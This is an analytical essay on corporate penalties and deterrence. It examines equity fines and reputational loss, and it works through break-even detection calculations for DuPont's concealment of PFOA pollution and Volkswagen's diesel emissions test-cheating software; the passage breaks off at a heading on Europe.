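How a company raises the money for a fine also affects who pays. In Atkinson's model, the company generally prefers to borrow, which makes insolvency more likely. In an earlier paper, *Corporate Sanctions and Capital Structure*, Atkinson argued that shareholders prefer to sell assets, which shifts costs onto creditors and eliminates some employees' jobs.

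Shareholders are best placed to press managers for better conduct, but they have little reason to do so. Coffee (2022), in *Crime and the Corporation*, reported that institutions hold on average over 70% of the shares of large listed American companies, and that the three largest asset managers alone hold over 23%. Those three and a few other funds together have enough votes to replace a board, but they own shares in so many companies that a penalty on one hardly affects them. If a company makes up 0.5% of a fund's portfolio and a fine takes 10% of the company's value, the fund loses 0.05% of its value.

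### Why courts and prosecutors hold back

Coffee argued in 1981 that judges rarely imposed large fines because they knew the fines would fall on people who had done nothing wrong. Even in the famous electrical equipment price-fixing case of the 1950s, the average corporate fine was $16,550. General Electric paid the most, $437,500, well under 1% of its profit. Prosecutors were cautious too. Between 1967 and 1970, the Justice Department recommended the maximum antitrust fine, then $50,000 per count, in fewer than a third of the cases it won.

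Regulators may also trade a lower penalty for a quick remedy. In 1980 the US Consumer Product Safety Commission settled with Bassett Furniture, whose unsafe cribs had strangled several infants. The commission could have sought $1 million but accepted $175,000 in return for the company's agreement to advertise the defect and provide a free repair kit. Two commissioners dissented because they thought a company with $281 million in annual sales could afford both the full fine and the advertising. The majority did not want to delay the repairs by going to court. Settling may have prevented more deaths, but it also lowered the penalty a company could expect for hiding a later defect.

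The US Sentencing Guidelines provide for a lower fine when a larger one would threaten a company's survival, and the Environmental Protection Agency and the Federal Trade Commission have similar rules. In *Corporate Liability, Collateral Consequences, and Capital Structure*, Atkinson showed that the vast majority of American bodies that penalize organizations have such policies and apply them. His evidence from listed companies suggests that officials often misjudge a company's financial health.

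A company can take advantage of this caution. In Atkinson's 2024 model, shareholders load the company with debt before it breaks the law, so that a full fine might bankrupt it. The prosecutor reduces the fine to avoid job losses, and the misconduct is profitable even though detection is certain. The model shows that companies have this incentive, but does not measure how many act on it. If any do, better detection alone would not deter them.

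Governments have other reasons to be lenient. Auriol, Hjelmeng and Søreide (2023), in *Corporate criminals in a market context*, argued that a government gains little from punishing a domestic company for harm done abroad, because its own citizens benefit from the company's jobs and taxes. Their review of 50 cases in five European countries supported the prediction that the size of the sanction depends on where the crime took place. They also found signs that heavy fines in markets with few competitors may lead to mergers too small for the authorities to block, which would harm consumers.

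Some of this restraint is justified, because very high penalties can force innocent companies to settle. In Coffee's example, a company faces a $30 million claim with a 10% chance of success. Its expected loss is $3 million, so settling for $2.5 million makes sense even if it did nothing wrong. After prosecutors charged the major makers of corrugated boxes with price-fixing in 1978, most defendants settled the private lawsuits for an estimated $310 million in total. Two of the largest, Continental Group and Mead, pleaded not guilty and were acquitted. An acquittal does not prove innocence, but some of the smaller companies may have settled only because they could not afford to wait for a trial.

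High penalties may also lead offenders to put more effort into avoiding detection, as Polinsky and Shavell noted. Other economists argue that companies will monitor their employees less if discovering and reporting a crime becomes too expensive. Reduced fines for self-reporting are meant to solve this problem.

### The equity fine

Coffee's solution in 1981 was the equity fine, which a company pays in newly issued shares instead of cash. Suppose a company has 900 million shares worth $10 each, and a court orders it to issue another 100 million to a fund for crime victims. The fund now owns 10% of the company, worth $900 million, and the value of the existing shareholders' stake falls from $9 billion to $8.1 billion. The company has lost no cash, so it has no new reason to close a factory or default on a loan.

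An equity fine can also reach profits the company has yet to earn, because the share price reflects them. This makes it useful against a young company with a high valuation and little cash. Managers would lose too, because their stock options would fall in value, and a buyer could use the fund's shares to start a hostile takeover. Coffee suggested fines that rise with each conviction, for example 1% of the shares for the first, 5% for the second and 20% for the third. In *Rethinking Corporate Prosecutions* (2021), on the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, he proposed fines of 10% to 20% of a company's stock.

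Atkinson's model supports making companies pay fines by issuing shares. Such a fine doesn't make bankruptcy more likely, so the prosecutor has no reason to reduce it. Shareholders therefore expect to pay in full, and the company obeys the law. But the model assumes that violations are always detected. If detection is unlikely, the fine needed for deterrence may again exceed the company's value.

The equity fine only partly gets around the deterrence trap, contrary to what Coffee wrote. It raises the practical limit on a fine from the cash a company can find to the market value of its shares. At a 10% chance of detection, a fine of 20% of the shares deters gains of up to 2% of the company's value, and even taking every share would deter only gains of up to 10%.

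The usual objection is that the fine punishes innocent shareholders. Coffee answered that a cash fine already does so, and that losing part of one investment is easier to bear than losing one's only job. He added that shareholders could sue the responsible managers to recover the money, although he wrote elsewhere in the same article that the obstacles to such lawsuits seemed overwhelming. In an article for the Oxford law blog, he accepted that the fine might seem harsh to shareholders but insisted that a penalty deters only if someone feels it (Coffee, 2021).

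Shareholders probably would not then supervise managers more closely, because diversified investors would barely notice an equity fine either. Coffee also hoped that investors would mark down the shares of companies that seemed likely to break the law, so that part of the punishment would come before the crime. But investors can do this only if they can tell which companies are hiding something, and they are more likely to recognize a company with several convictions than one that has kept its secret.

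Equity fines also pose practical difficulties. Coffee suggested valuing the shares at their price before the indictment, but a private company has no market price. In the 2021 proposal he wrote that the fine would need legislation, which business would bitterly resist. The Australian Law Reform Commission did embrace the idea in the 1980s, according to *Equity fines for corporate crime*.

### Lost reputation

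A company may also lose business when people learn what it hid. Customers may demand lower prices and investors higher returns. Researchers estimate this reputational loss by comparing the fall in the share price with the company's expected legal costs.

Armour's blog post on Volkswagen summarizes two such studies, by Karpoff and colleagues (2005) and by Armour and colleagues (2010). The studies found reputational losses only when a company had harmed people who trade with it. When it had harmed third parties, for example by polluting, its shares fell by no more than the expected legal liability. One plausible explanation is that customers expect a company that has cheated other customers to cheat them too, but may see no threat to the product when it pollutes a river.

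Armour thought Volkswagen fitted this pattern. Its shares fell by 40%, then recovered to just under 20% below their earlier price. He judged the remaining loss similar to the roughly $18 billion the company had set aside, which left little room for a separate reputational loss. The comparison is rough, because many other things can move a share price over several months. The case also does not cleanly separate the two kinds of harm, because the victims included both the people who breathed the exhaust and the customers who had bought the cars. Volkswagen had by then agreed in principle to repair or buy back the American cars and compensate their owners, which may have limited the damage to its reputation among customers.

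In 1981 Coffee thought that stigma mattered less to a company than to an individual, but by 2022 he wrote that listed companies often lose more in reputation than in cash fines. His later view is compatible with the studies Armour described if most of those companies had cheated customers or investors.

Coffee also observed that even record fines seldom affect a company's share price, and that prices seem mostly to rise after cash fines. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because the price may already have fallen when the misconduct came to light, and a rise on the day of the fine may mean only that investors had expected a larger one.

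If the pattern holds, concealment that harms outsiders needs a larger legal penalty than concealment that harms customers. In the earlier example, a company with a $100 million gain and a 10% chance of detection must stand to lose at least $1 billion if caught. If cheated customers would take away $600 million of business, legal penalties must make up the other $400 million. If the victims are neighbours who never buy from the company, legal penalties must make up the full $1 billion.

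### Sanctions other than fines

Governments can also bar a company from public contracts, which Auriol and colleagues list among the indirect consequences of a criminal conviction. If the company earns $400 million a year from such contracts, a three-year ban costs it $1.2 billion. The threat means little to a company that doesn't sell to governments. A ban also loses the government a supplier, so officials may be as reluctant to impose a long ban as a large fine.

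A regulator that licenses a product can suspend the licence. If the product earns $1 billion a year, an 18-month suspension costs the company $1.5 billion, whether or not it has that much cash. The cost also rises with the product's earnings, so the regulator does not have to estimate the gain before acting.

Permanent withdrawal or forfeiture of a product deters concealment best when the hidden problem would have been cheap to fix. Suppose a company hides a defect to avoid a $50 million redesign of a product worth $2 billion. If detection means losing the product, concealment is unprofitable at any chance of detection above 2.5%. But if disclosure would have ended sales anyway, withdrawal takes away only what the company would have lost by being honest, and the company keeps what it earned in the meantime. Deterrence then requires an additional penalty.

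Courts can also put a company on probation and supervise how it operates. In 1981 Coffee thought probation could be a useful deterrent because managers dislike losing their autonomy, but by 2022 he was sceptical that companies could be rehabilitated. He also opposed the corporate "death sentence", in which a company loses its legal right to exist, because it would hurt innocent and powerless people more than any sanction now in use. Suspending one product does less damage but still harms customers who depend on it. A regulator will hesitate to withdraw the only drug for a disease, so the threat of suspension is most credible when customers can easily buy something else.

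## Delay between offence and penalty: DuPont and PFOA

The calculations so far assume that the gain and the penalty arrive together. In practice a company collects the gain at once and pays the penalty years later, if at all, and it can invest the money in the meantime. If it earns a yearly return r, a penalty F due in t years costs it today only

F / (1 + r)^t

Short-term US government debt paid 9.8% interest in 1984, a rate at which money doubles about every seven and a half years. A company facing a $1 billion penalty in 33 years could cover it by investing about $46 million today at that rate. For a company that keeps its gain, the break-even detection probability becomes G(1 + r)^t / F, where G is the gain, F is the penalty, r is the interest rate and t is the delay in years. At 9.8%, this probability doubles with about every seven and a half years of delay.

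DuPont's payments for PFOA came decades late. Lawsuits forced the company to hand over thousands of internal documents, which Shapira and Zingales used to reconstruct a May 1984 decision.

### What DuPont knew by May 1984

By the early 1960s DuPont's chief toxicologist had found that PFOA, which staff called C-8, enlarged the livers of rats and rabbits. In 1978 a company doctor noted raised liver enzymes in workers' blood, and by the end of the decade DuPont knew that PFOA does not break down and builds up in the body. In 1981 its supplier, 3M, reported eye and nostril defects in the fetuses of exposed rats. DuPont moved women away from the chemical and monitored seven pregnant workers, two of whom had babies with defects of the eyes or nostrils. Seven births are too few to establish a cause, but the rate was above the one in five that DuPont's own guidelines treated as alarming.

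In 1984 DuPont employees quietly collected tap water near the plant and found PFOA in the supplies of Lubeck, West Virginia, and Little Hocking, Ohio. Twenty years later the Environmental Protection Agency accused the company of illegally failing to report either the contaminated water or the chemical's passage into a worker's fetus (Goldblatt 2004, *DuPont faces fine over C-8 reporting*). DuPont denied any wrongdoing.

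The managers who met in Wilmington that May had a more reassuring picture. *C-8 Meeting Summary* (Schmid, 1984), a DuPont memo, recorded a consensus that long-term exposure at low levels posed no health hazard. The charts for the meeting described PFOA as moderately toxic but not as a cause of cancer or birth defects. *C-8 Environmental Status* (Raines, 1983), an earlier memo to colleagues, had also reported no known medical problems. Shapira and Zingales point out that the 1984 memo left out key findings held elsewhere in the company. Some of those present may have sincerely thought the neighbours were safe. US law required companies to report information that reasonably supported a conclusion of substantial risk, and this wording made it easy for them to persuade themselves they had nothing to report.

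Shapira and Zingales identify three options for the meeting to consider: stop using PFOA, keep using it and reduce emissions, or keep using it without reducing them. Schmid expected the legal and medical departments to favour eliminating emissions, and the product group to reply that the business could not afford it. The available measures threatened the future of the Teflon powder business, though their cost looked small for DuPont as a whole. The decision would depend on the company's image and its legal liability.

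According to Shapira and Zingales, DuPont chose to continue without reducing emissions. Schmid's memo records no such decision. It contains a prediction that DuPont would eventually eliminate the emissions in some way that did not hurt the business, and a proposal to discuss the tap-water results again, which had arrived only the day before the meeting. EWG (2003), an environmental advocacy group, reported that the plant's releases rose from 37,000 pounds in 1984 to 86,806 pounds in 1999, and that DuPont kept the water results from both communities and their regulators for nearly two decades. The managers may have repeatedly postponed the decision without ever formally choosing to pollute, but the effect on the neighbours was the same.

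### The calculation for shareholders

The cheapest measure on the charts was an incinerator costing $1 million to build and $1 million a year to run. To value the running costs in 1984 money, Shapira and Zingales subtracted expected inflation of 4.2% from the 9.8% interest rate. At the resulting real rate of 5.6%, $1 million a year forever is worth about $17.9 million. Adding the construction cost gives $18.8 million, the amount DuPont saved by not building the incinerator.

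They then assumed that managers in 1984 could foresee every legal payment up to 2017. The table discounts each payment at 9.8%. It leaves out DuPont's settlement with the Tennants, the farming family whose lawsuit exposed the pollution, because the amount is secret.

| Year | Payment | Amount | Value in 1984 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1997 | West Virginia state fine | $0.2 million | under $0.1 million |
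| 2005 | Settlement of drinking-water class action | $107 million | $15 million |
| 2005 | Health study and medical monitoring | $350 million | $49 million |
| 2005 | Settlement with the Environmental Protection Agency | $16.5 million | $2.3 million |
| 2017 | Settlement of about 3,500 personal lawsuits | $670 million | $31 million |
| | Total | $1,144 million | $97 million |

Shapira and Zingales round the total to $100 million, which gives their 19% break-even probability. They also write that a $1 billion sanction in 2017 was equivalent to $100 million in 1984, but at their own interest rate it was worth less than $50 million. The total is close to $100 million because two-thirds of it comes from the 2005 settlements.

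Earlier payment would have made a large difference. Shapira and Zingales calculate that if DuPont had paid everything ten years sooner, the sanctions would have been worth $255 million in 1984 and the break-even probability would have been 7.4%. For payment twenty years sooner, they give $746 million and 2.5%, though discounting at 9.8% gives about $650 million and 2.9%.

Only the settlement with the Environmental Protection Agency punished DuPont for failing to report what it knew. DuPont agreed to pay a $10.25 million fine and spend $6.25 million on environmental projects. EPA (2005) called the fine the largest civil administrative penalty it had ever obtained under an environmental law. DuPont admitted no liability, according to the Los Angeles Times' *DuPont Settles Charges That It Hid Toxic Risk Data*. In 1984 money, the settlement cost about an eighth as much as the incinerator. A manager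 who was certain DuPont would have to pay the settlement, and expected no other sanction, would still have saved the company money by staying silent.

### Did managers think the risk was below 19%?

Shapira and Zingales acknowledge that nobody knows what probability the managers had in mind. The charts included an estimate of the odds that air at a nearby trailer park would exceed DuPont's workplace limit, but no estimate of the odds or cost of a lawsuit.

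To argue that the perceived risk was low, Shapira and Zingales list four unlikely events that led to the payments:

- The Tennants found Robert Bilott, a lawyer who normally defended chemical companies, through a family connection.
- DuPont's staff wrote frank emails without realizing that a court could order the company to produce them.
- West Virginia's highest court had just begun to let people exposed to a toxic substance recover the cost of medical checks without proving that they were ill.
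- Bilott's team spent settlement money on a health study of about 65,000 people, which an independent panel of scientists used to link PFOA to six diseases.

A perceived risk below 19% is plausible, but the four events do not establish it. If each event had a 50% chance and they were independent, the chance of all four was 6.25%. That is the chance of this particular sequence, and a company can be caught in many ways. Another lawyer might have found another document, or a different court might have allowed a different claim. The health study also did more to increase the payments than to expose DuPont. DuPont's roughly fifty years without exposure and the many late reports during the agency's 1991 amnesty are better evidence of a low probability.

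### How far the 19% depends on its assumptions

The right interest rate is uncertain. Shapira and Zingales used the rate on three-month government debt, but the ten-year rate, which their appendix gives as 13.5% in May 1984, better suits payments decades away. They also assumed that the incinerator would run forever, although DuPont stopped using PFOA in 2013. The table varies both assumptions and keeps inflation at 4.2%.

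| Interest rate | Sanctions in 1984 money | Cost of incinerator run forever | Break-even p | Break-even p if the incinerator stops in 2013 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7% | $186 million | $37 million | 20% | 11% |
| 9.8% | $97 million | $19 million | 19% | 16% |
| 13.5% | $43 million | $12 million | 27% | 25% |

A higher discount rate lowers the present value of both the incinerator's cost and the sanctions, so the break-even point moves less than it would if only the sanctions were discounted.

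Hindsight about timing matters more. If the managers had expected the same $1.14 billion of payments after only five years, those payments would have been worth about $720 million in 1984, and silence would have been profitable only if the chance of detection was below 2.6%. It is also unclear whether they expected payments of that size. Shapira and Zingales rely on an internal description of PFOA as DuPont's "number one legal issue", but they date it to the 1980s in one passage and to the early 1990s in another.

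The incinerator would not have spared DuPont all of the sanctions either. Schmid's memo defined the liability at stake as only what would build up from 1984 onwards, because the company was already liable for the previous 32 years. If half of the later payments were for pollution before the meeting, the incinerator could have saved at most about $50 million, and the break-even probability rises to about 38%.

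The gain from concealment may also have been much larger than $19 million. Shapira and Zingales value the profits that depended on PFOA at about $1.1 billion in 1984 dollars. If disclosure had carried a one-in-ten chance of ending that business, silence would have been worth another $110 million on average, which is more than all the sanctions in the table. DuPont would then have profited from silence even if exposure had been certain. A regulator might have demanded only cleaner production, so the true gain lies somewhere between these figures.

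Sanctions after 2017 support the opposite conclusion. DuPont and two companies that took over parts of its business, Chemours and Corteva, agreed to a $1.19 billion nationwide settlement over drinking water contaminated with PFAS, the family of chemicals that includes PFOA. The American Bazaar also reported their $875 million settlement with New Jersey, which they will pay over 25 years. DuPont (2025) put the present value of that settlement at about $500 million before tax. In June 2026 Chemours agreed to pay $450 million in a federal settlement that left DuPont's liability for past violations unresolved, according to Fortune's *US says chemical maker Chemours will pay $450M to settle forever chemicals* (2026).

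These settlements cover other chemicals and sites, and DuPont shares the cost of the first two. Even if DuPont had paid all three alone, in 2023, 2025 and 2026, they would add about $50 million in 1984 money and lower the break-even probability to 13%. Fortune valued the New Jersey settlement at up to $2 billion, which would lower the probability to about 10%. Shapira and Zingales expected later sanctions to change little, and they were broadly right for a decision made in 1984.

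### What the pollution cost other people

Shapira and Zingales estimated the harm to society at $369 million in 1984 dollars, nearly twenty times the cost of the incinerator. They counted only cases of the six diseases among the 70,000 people in the nearest water districts from 1984 to 2013. For each disease they used the lower end of the scientists' range, which gave 21 extra kidney cancers and 140 extra cases of thyroid disease a year. They added medical costs and valued each death at $3.6 million. The total excludes environmental damage and the suffering of people who survived.

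They call the estimate ultraconservative, but some of its inputs may not be low. At 140 extra cases a year, thyroid disease alone would account for about 4,000 over 29 years. They also report that doctors had diagnosed the six diseases in only 3,500 residents by 2012. Those residents were pursuing claims against DuPont, and many others may have been ill without suing.

The incinerator would also have prevented only part of the harm. According to Schmid's charts, the plant released 16,000 pounds of PFOA a year into water and another 16,000 into the air, and the incinerator would have treated only exhaust from the powder dryers. To address the water releases, DuPont planned to switch to another chemical. Still, the incinerator would have cost $18.8 million, so it was worth building if it prevented just over 5% of the estimated harm. The conclusion that DuPont could profit while making society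 worse off therefore holds even if the estimate is several times too high.

### Why a heavier sanction might produce more secrecy

A larger penalty makes hiding evidence more valuable. Suppose a company can spend $5 million on secrecy to cut its chance of detection from 20% to 10%. With a $20 million penalty, secrecy saves only $2 million on average, so the company doesn't pay for it. With a $200 million penalty, secrecy saves $20 million, so the company pays for it, and the expected penalty falls from $40 million to $20 million. That is still more than the $4 million expected under the smaller penalty, so the larger penalty increases deterrence, but by much less than tenfold.

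DuPont's conduct fits this account. A company lawyer held workshops on what employees should not write down about PFOA, and executives who received a 1994 memo on its effects had to return their numbered copies for shredding. In 1991, DuPont's scientists asked for money to study exposure, and executives decided to wait until someone sued. DuPont also used several names for the chemical in its reports to regulators. These events show that DuPont suppressed information when it expected serious liability, but not that a heavier sanction would have led it to suppress more. Shapira and Zingales add that very large fines might bankrupt the few companies that are caught and weaken political support for protecting the environment.

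### Remedies aimed at information and delay

Shapira and Zingales would let insiders sue polluters on the government's behalf and keep part of the proceeds, as the False Claims Act allows in cases of fraud against the United States. They prefer this to leaving the case to a regulator, who may be too close to the industry. The West Virginia official who signed an early agreement with DuPont later joined the consulting firm that DuPont hired to carry it out.

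They suspect that someone at DuPont would have spoken up for a reward of tens of millions of dollars. But the agency's settlement was $16.5 million, and the 15% share they cite for the False Claims Act would have been about $2.5 million. A reward of tens of millions would require much larger public penalties or a share of what the victims recover.

Prejudgment interest, which a defendant owes for the time between the injury and the judgment, would address the delay directly. Shapira and Zingales want courts to award it more readily and to compound it. Over 33 years at 9.8%, a $100 million debt grows to about $420 million with simple interest, which most courts use, and to about $2.2 billion with compound interest. Only compounding removes the company's profit from waiting. Courts would have to avoid counting inflation twice, however, because a jury in 2017 may already value an injury at 2017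 prices, and a full market rate also compensates for inflation.

Shapira and Zingales also recommend that courts make companies fund independent research into the risks they create, to stop them profiting from ignorance. They propose taxing settlements that require victims to keep quiet, because one victim's evidence can alert others.

The remaining major proposal concerns the board. The documents contain no sign that DuPont's directors or chief executives took an active part in the PFOA decisions. Delaware, whose law governs many large American companies, requires directors to set up a system for monitoring legal compliance and to act on its warnings. Its courts have recently treated missing records about a critical risk as evidence against directors, which gives directors less reason to avoid written records. In 2025, however, the state legislature narrowed shareholders' access to company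 records.

Better-informed directors might still not have disclosed the contamination. If Shapira and Zingales's figures are right, a board that knew everything and cared only about the share price would have stayed silent. Oversight duties change that decision only if directors expect to be penalised personally, and most of DuPont's 1984 board had died or retired before the national press took up the story.

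## Volkswagen: the gain from emissions software against its cost

DuPont's managers in 1984 could expect any penalty to be decades away, but Volkswagen paid much sooner. It began selling rigged diesel cars in the United States in 2008 and admitted the deception in September 2015. Within nine months it agreed to pay American customers and authorities roughly $15 billion (Parloff, 2018, *How VW Paid $25 Billion for ‘Dieselgate’ — and Got Off Easy*). The eventual bill was several times larger than any published estimate of what the company had saved. But the managers who chose the deception had to guess both the odds of being caught and the size of the penalty.

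### How the software recognized a test

American regulators test a car's exhaust on rollers, which let the wheels turn while the car stays in place. The driver follows a fixed pattern of speeds. The standard city test lasts 1,877 seconds and covers about 11 miles. In *How They Did It*, Contag, Li and colleagues, computer scientists who studied the engine software, explain that the test conditions are standardized and public so that any independent tester can repeat them fairly. Manufacturers therefore also know exactly what a test looks like.

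Volkswagen's engine computer used readings such as elapsed time and distance travelled to detect when the car was following the test pattern. It then ran the pollution controls at full strength. Otherwise it cut them back, and some cars emitted up to 40 times the legal limit of nitrogen oxides, gases that cause smog and damage the lungs.

Running the controls all the time had drawbacks that customers would have noticed. One device stores nitrogen oxides for 30 to 300 seconds, and the engine must then burn extra fuel for a few seconds to clear it, producing more soot. Larger engines injected a urea solution into the exhaust instead. Audi, a Volkswagen subsidiary, programmed these engines to inject less of it on the road so that the cars could have a smaller urea tank, a bigger boot and longer gaps between services.

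These details about Audi come from the Justice Department's *Rule 11 Plea Agreement*, which contains a statement of facts that Volkswagen admitted in 2017. The statement also describes how the company refined the deception. In 2012 parts began to fail in some American cars, and engineers suspected that the cars were staying in test mode on the road, which strained the exhaust system. They reprogrammed the cars to start in road mode and switch to test mode only when the software detected a test. They also made the software check whether the steering wheel was being turned, since nobody turns it when a car is on rollers. In 2014 Volkswagen installed the new software in cars that customers already owned, and told owners and regulators that the update was an improvement.

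A laboratory test could hardly have exposed the cheating, because the car met the legal limits during the test. Contag and colleagues called discovery during a test nearly impossible, which leaves regulators relying on heavy fines. Contag's team had to examine the software itself, and found a potential cheating function in 406 of the 926 versions they analysed.

### What honest cars would have cost

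BMW and Mercedes used urea systems in the diesel cars they sold in America. Armour's post for the University of Oxford cited analysts who thought Volkswagen could have saved up to $4.8 billion worldwide by not licensing the technology from Mercedes. Storbeck reached a similar figure by a different calculation in *Dirty money*, a 2015 column for the financial commentary service Breakingviews. Meeting American limits probably required both main emissions technologies, which typically added about €400 to the cost of a car. Volkswagen had said the scandal involved some 10.8 million cars, so it saved at most €4.3 billion.

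Storbeck also gave a much lower figure of less than €200 million for equipping only the 482,000 of those cars that were in the United States. According to Parloff, American rules allowed about one-sixth of the nitrogen oxides that Europe then permitted. The worldwide estimates are therefore too high, since they include the cost of making millions of European cars meet a standard that never applied to them. The American figure is too low because it leaves out whatever Volkswagen saved by cheating on European tests.

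All these estimates assume that a cleaner car would have sold as well as the rigged one. But according to the facts the company admitted, Volkswagen supervisors concluded in 2006 that they could not build a diesel that both met the American limits and attracted enough buyers. If they were right, the honest alternative was to stay out of the American diesel market, and the gain from the software was the profit on cars Volkswagen would not otherwise have sold.

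Storbeck estimated the operating profit on all the affected cars at €12.1 billion, or about €1,100 per car. At that average, the American cars earned about €540 million. Even these profits may understate what the managers hoped to gain, because clean diesels were central to a ten-year plan, announced in 2008, to triple American sales and overtake Toyota and General Motors as the world's leading carmaker. Nobody has published an estimate of what that position was worth to Volkswagen.

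### The break-even probability

Volkswagen's first full estimate of the cost was the €16.4 billion, or $18.4 billion, that it set aside in its 2015 accounts. By 2025 its own estimate had risen to more than €30 billion, or about $34 billion, as Connor (2025), in *4 ex-VW managers guilty of fraud over diesel test scandal*, reported. Dividing each estimate of the gain by each estimate of the cost gives the break-even detection probability:

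| Estimate of the gain | Cost of $18.4 billion (2015 accounts) | Cost of $34 billion (2025 estimate) |
|---|---|---|
| $4.8 billion (analysts cited by Armour) | 26% | 14% |
| €4.3 billion (Breakingviews) | 26% | 14% |

The table uses G/F because both cost figures are totals that already include compensation and repairs. Armour estimated about 25%, based on a gain of $5 billion and a cost of $18 billion. Those figures give 28% if Volkswagen kept the gain and 22% if it had to return the gain on top of the cost.

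Delay changes the result less than it did for DuPont. If the payments came on average five years after the savings, and money earned 5% a year, the 14% would rise to about 18%.

The answer is very different for the United States alone. By early 2018, Volkswagen had paid American authorities and customers $25 billion, by Parloff's count. It had saved about €200 million on American cars, so the break-even probability of being caught is below 1%. Using the estimated profit on those cars as the gain raises it to only 2.4%. A manager who had foreseen the American penalty would have needed to be almost certain of escaping it for the software to be worth using.

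Lost reputation probably added little to Volkswagen's total cost. The company's shares lost about €55.6 billion in the months after the admission, but by February 2018 their price was slightly higher than before the scandal. The Global Fuel Economy Initiative's *Taking stock of the VW settlement agreement* (2016) reported that the company's worldwide sales fell by only 2% in 2015. The share price recovery is weak evidence, since prices move for many reasons, but it fits Armour's view that the initial fall mostly reflected expected legal costs.

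### From a road test to an admission

Until 2013, American regulators generally spot-checked manufacturers' results in their own laboratories, and the diesel Jetta passed easily in 2009. Detection began outside government, when the International Council on Clean Transportation, a research organization, paid researchers at West Virginia University to measure the exhaust of three diesel cars on the road as well as in the laboratory. A BMW did well, but a Volkswagen Jetta and Passat that had passed in the laboratory emitted up to 40 times the limit on the road.

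In March 2014, the researchers presented the discrepancy they had found. Some people at the presentation suspected cheating, but nobody outside the company and its suppliers had yet seen the software. For the next 17 months, California's air regulator, working with the Environmental Protection Agency, ran further tests and asked Volkswagen increasingly specific questions to get an explanation.

Volkswagen set up a task force to prepare answers. In October 2014 its employees told California regulators that driving patterns and technical problems accounted for the difference. The company also recalled cars for a software fix, but by early 2015 the regulator had found that the repaired cars still exceeded the limit on the road. The Justice Department's *Second Superseding Indictment* against six managers alleges that one of them wrote in June 2015 that the company needed "good arguments". It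 also alleges that a manager said another employee should not come to a meeting with the regulator, so that he would not have to lie knowingly.

The regulators then refused to certify Volkswagen's 2016 diesels, which the company could not sell in America without a certificate. On 18 August 2015 supervisors approved a script that kept the software secret at the next meeting. The next day an employee departed from the script and told California officials that some cars treated their exhaust differently on test rollers than on the road. Volkswagen formally admitted the cheating on 3 September, and the regulators made it public on 18 September in the California Air Resources Board's *EPA, California Notify Volkswagen of Clean Air Act Violations*.

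Volkswagen took longer to admit to the software in its larger engines. In March 2015 Audi staff assured California that these engines did not have the same problem, and the regulator approved them the next day. On 2 November Volkswagen publicly denied having installed forbidden software in them. Audi admitted it 17 days later.

The road tests raised suspicion, but Volkswagen admitted nothing for more than a year. Regulators then refused the certificate, which they could do without first proving that the company had cheated, and every further month of silence cost it sales. It is therefore hard to separate the effects of detection and penalty, because the lost sales were a penalty that also forced the facts out. The employee who spoke up may also have acted from conscience. If he had followed the script, the company might have held out for longer.

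Armour suggests why nobody at the top started an internal investigation. Suppose a chief executive hears a rumour of cheating, thinks there is a 10% chance that it will become public and expects that to cost $18 billion. Doing nothing costs $1.8 billion on average. If he investigates, confirms the rumour and reports the cheating, the company is certain to pay, so reporting is cheaper only if it cuts the bill below $1.8 billion. If he investigates and says nothing, he makes discovery more likely and becomes part of the deception. Cheating can therefore stay secret without the chief executive deciding to conceal it. Prosecutors allege that Volkswagen's chief executive knew of the illegal software by May 2014, which he denies.

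### What Volkswagen could have expected to pay

The Global Fuel Economy Initiative's list of earlier American settlements suggests why a manager might have thought the risk worth taking.

| Company and year | Settlement | Vehicles | Per vehicle |
|---|---|---|---|
| General Motors, 1995 | $45 million | 470,000 | $96 |
| Ford, 1998 | $8 million | 60,000 | $130 |
| Honda, 1998 | $267 million | 1.6 million | $167 |
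| Seven truck makers, 1998 | $1 billion in total | 1.3 million | $770 |
| Hyundai and Kia, 2014 | $350 million | 1.2 million | $292 |
| Volkswagen, first settlement, 2016 | $14.7 billion | 500,000 | $29,400 |

The Hyundai and Kia case concerned overstated fuel economy, so it is only a loose comparison. The Initiative's average penalty was $160 a vehicle, which seems to leave out the trucks. At that rate, Volkswagen would have owed just under $80 million, but it saved up to about $220 million on its American cars, so concealment would have been profitable even if detection were certain. At the truck makers' rate of $770 a vehicle, the penalty would have been about $370 million, and Volkswagen would have broken even at a detection probability of about 60%.

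These figures are evidence against the claim that detection mattered more than penalty size. Better testing alone would not have deterred a company that expected to pay what earlier offenders had paid. A larger penalty alone might not have worked either. If the managers thought the chance of detection was one in 200, even a $25 billion penalty had an expected cost of only $125 million, less than the saving. An estimate that low would not have been absurd, because laboratory tests could not reveal the software.

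By 2016, the law allowed a penalty of up to $37,500 per vehicle, or about $18 billion for 482,000 cars, but the authorities had never imposed anything close to the maximum. They treated Volkswagen differently for several reasons. The company could not readily repair the cars, so it had to offer to buy them back, at an estimated cost of $10 billion. It had also advertised them as clean and misled regulators for more than a year after the road tests.

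The calculation of the criminal fine shows how much of the total was compensation. Prosecutors put the loss at about $8.5 billion, after halving it because both sides might have lost at trial. They multiplied this by two to four, as the sentencing guidelines direct, which gave a range of $17.1 billion to $34.2 billion. They took about 20% off the bottom of the range for cooperation, then subtracted the $11 billion that Volkswagen had already agreed to pay to customers and for environmental repair, which left a fine of $2.8 billion. Civil penalties added $1.5 billion.

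There is little direct evidence of what Volkswagen's managers expected. In November 2006, after engineers had objected to the software, a supervisor decided to go ahead and told those present, in substance, not to get caught. He evidently thought that detection would matter and that they could avoid it. The best-known evidence about the penalty is a memo from August 2015, in which lawyers told Volkswagen that the largest fine ever imposed under the Clean Air Act was $100 million, in the Hyundai and Kia case. But the memo cannot explain the decision to cheat, because it came nine years later and the lawyers seem not to have known that the company had been lying to regulators.

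By April 2014, members of the task force had briefed a supervisor on the substantial fines per vehicle that Volkswagen could face, but the company went on hiding the software. This was less irrational than it looks, because Volkswagen had already made most of its gain and now faced a different choice, in which confessing meant paying for certain.

Let D be the cost of confessing and C the extra cost if the authorities later discover a cover-up. Continued concealment costs p(D + C) on average, so it is cheaper than confessing as long as

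p < D / (D + C)

If confessing costs $10 billion and a detected cover-up costs $5 billion more, hiding has the lower expected cost until the chance of detection reaches 67%. A heavy penalty might therefore have deterred the cheating in 2006, but by 2014 it gave managers a reason to keep the cheating secret, unless lying to regulators added a great deal to the penalty.

### The same software in Europe

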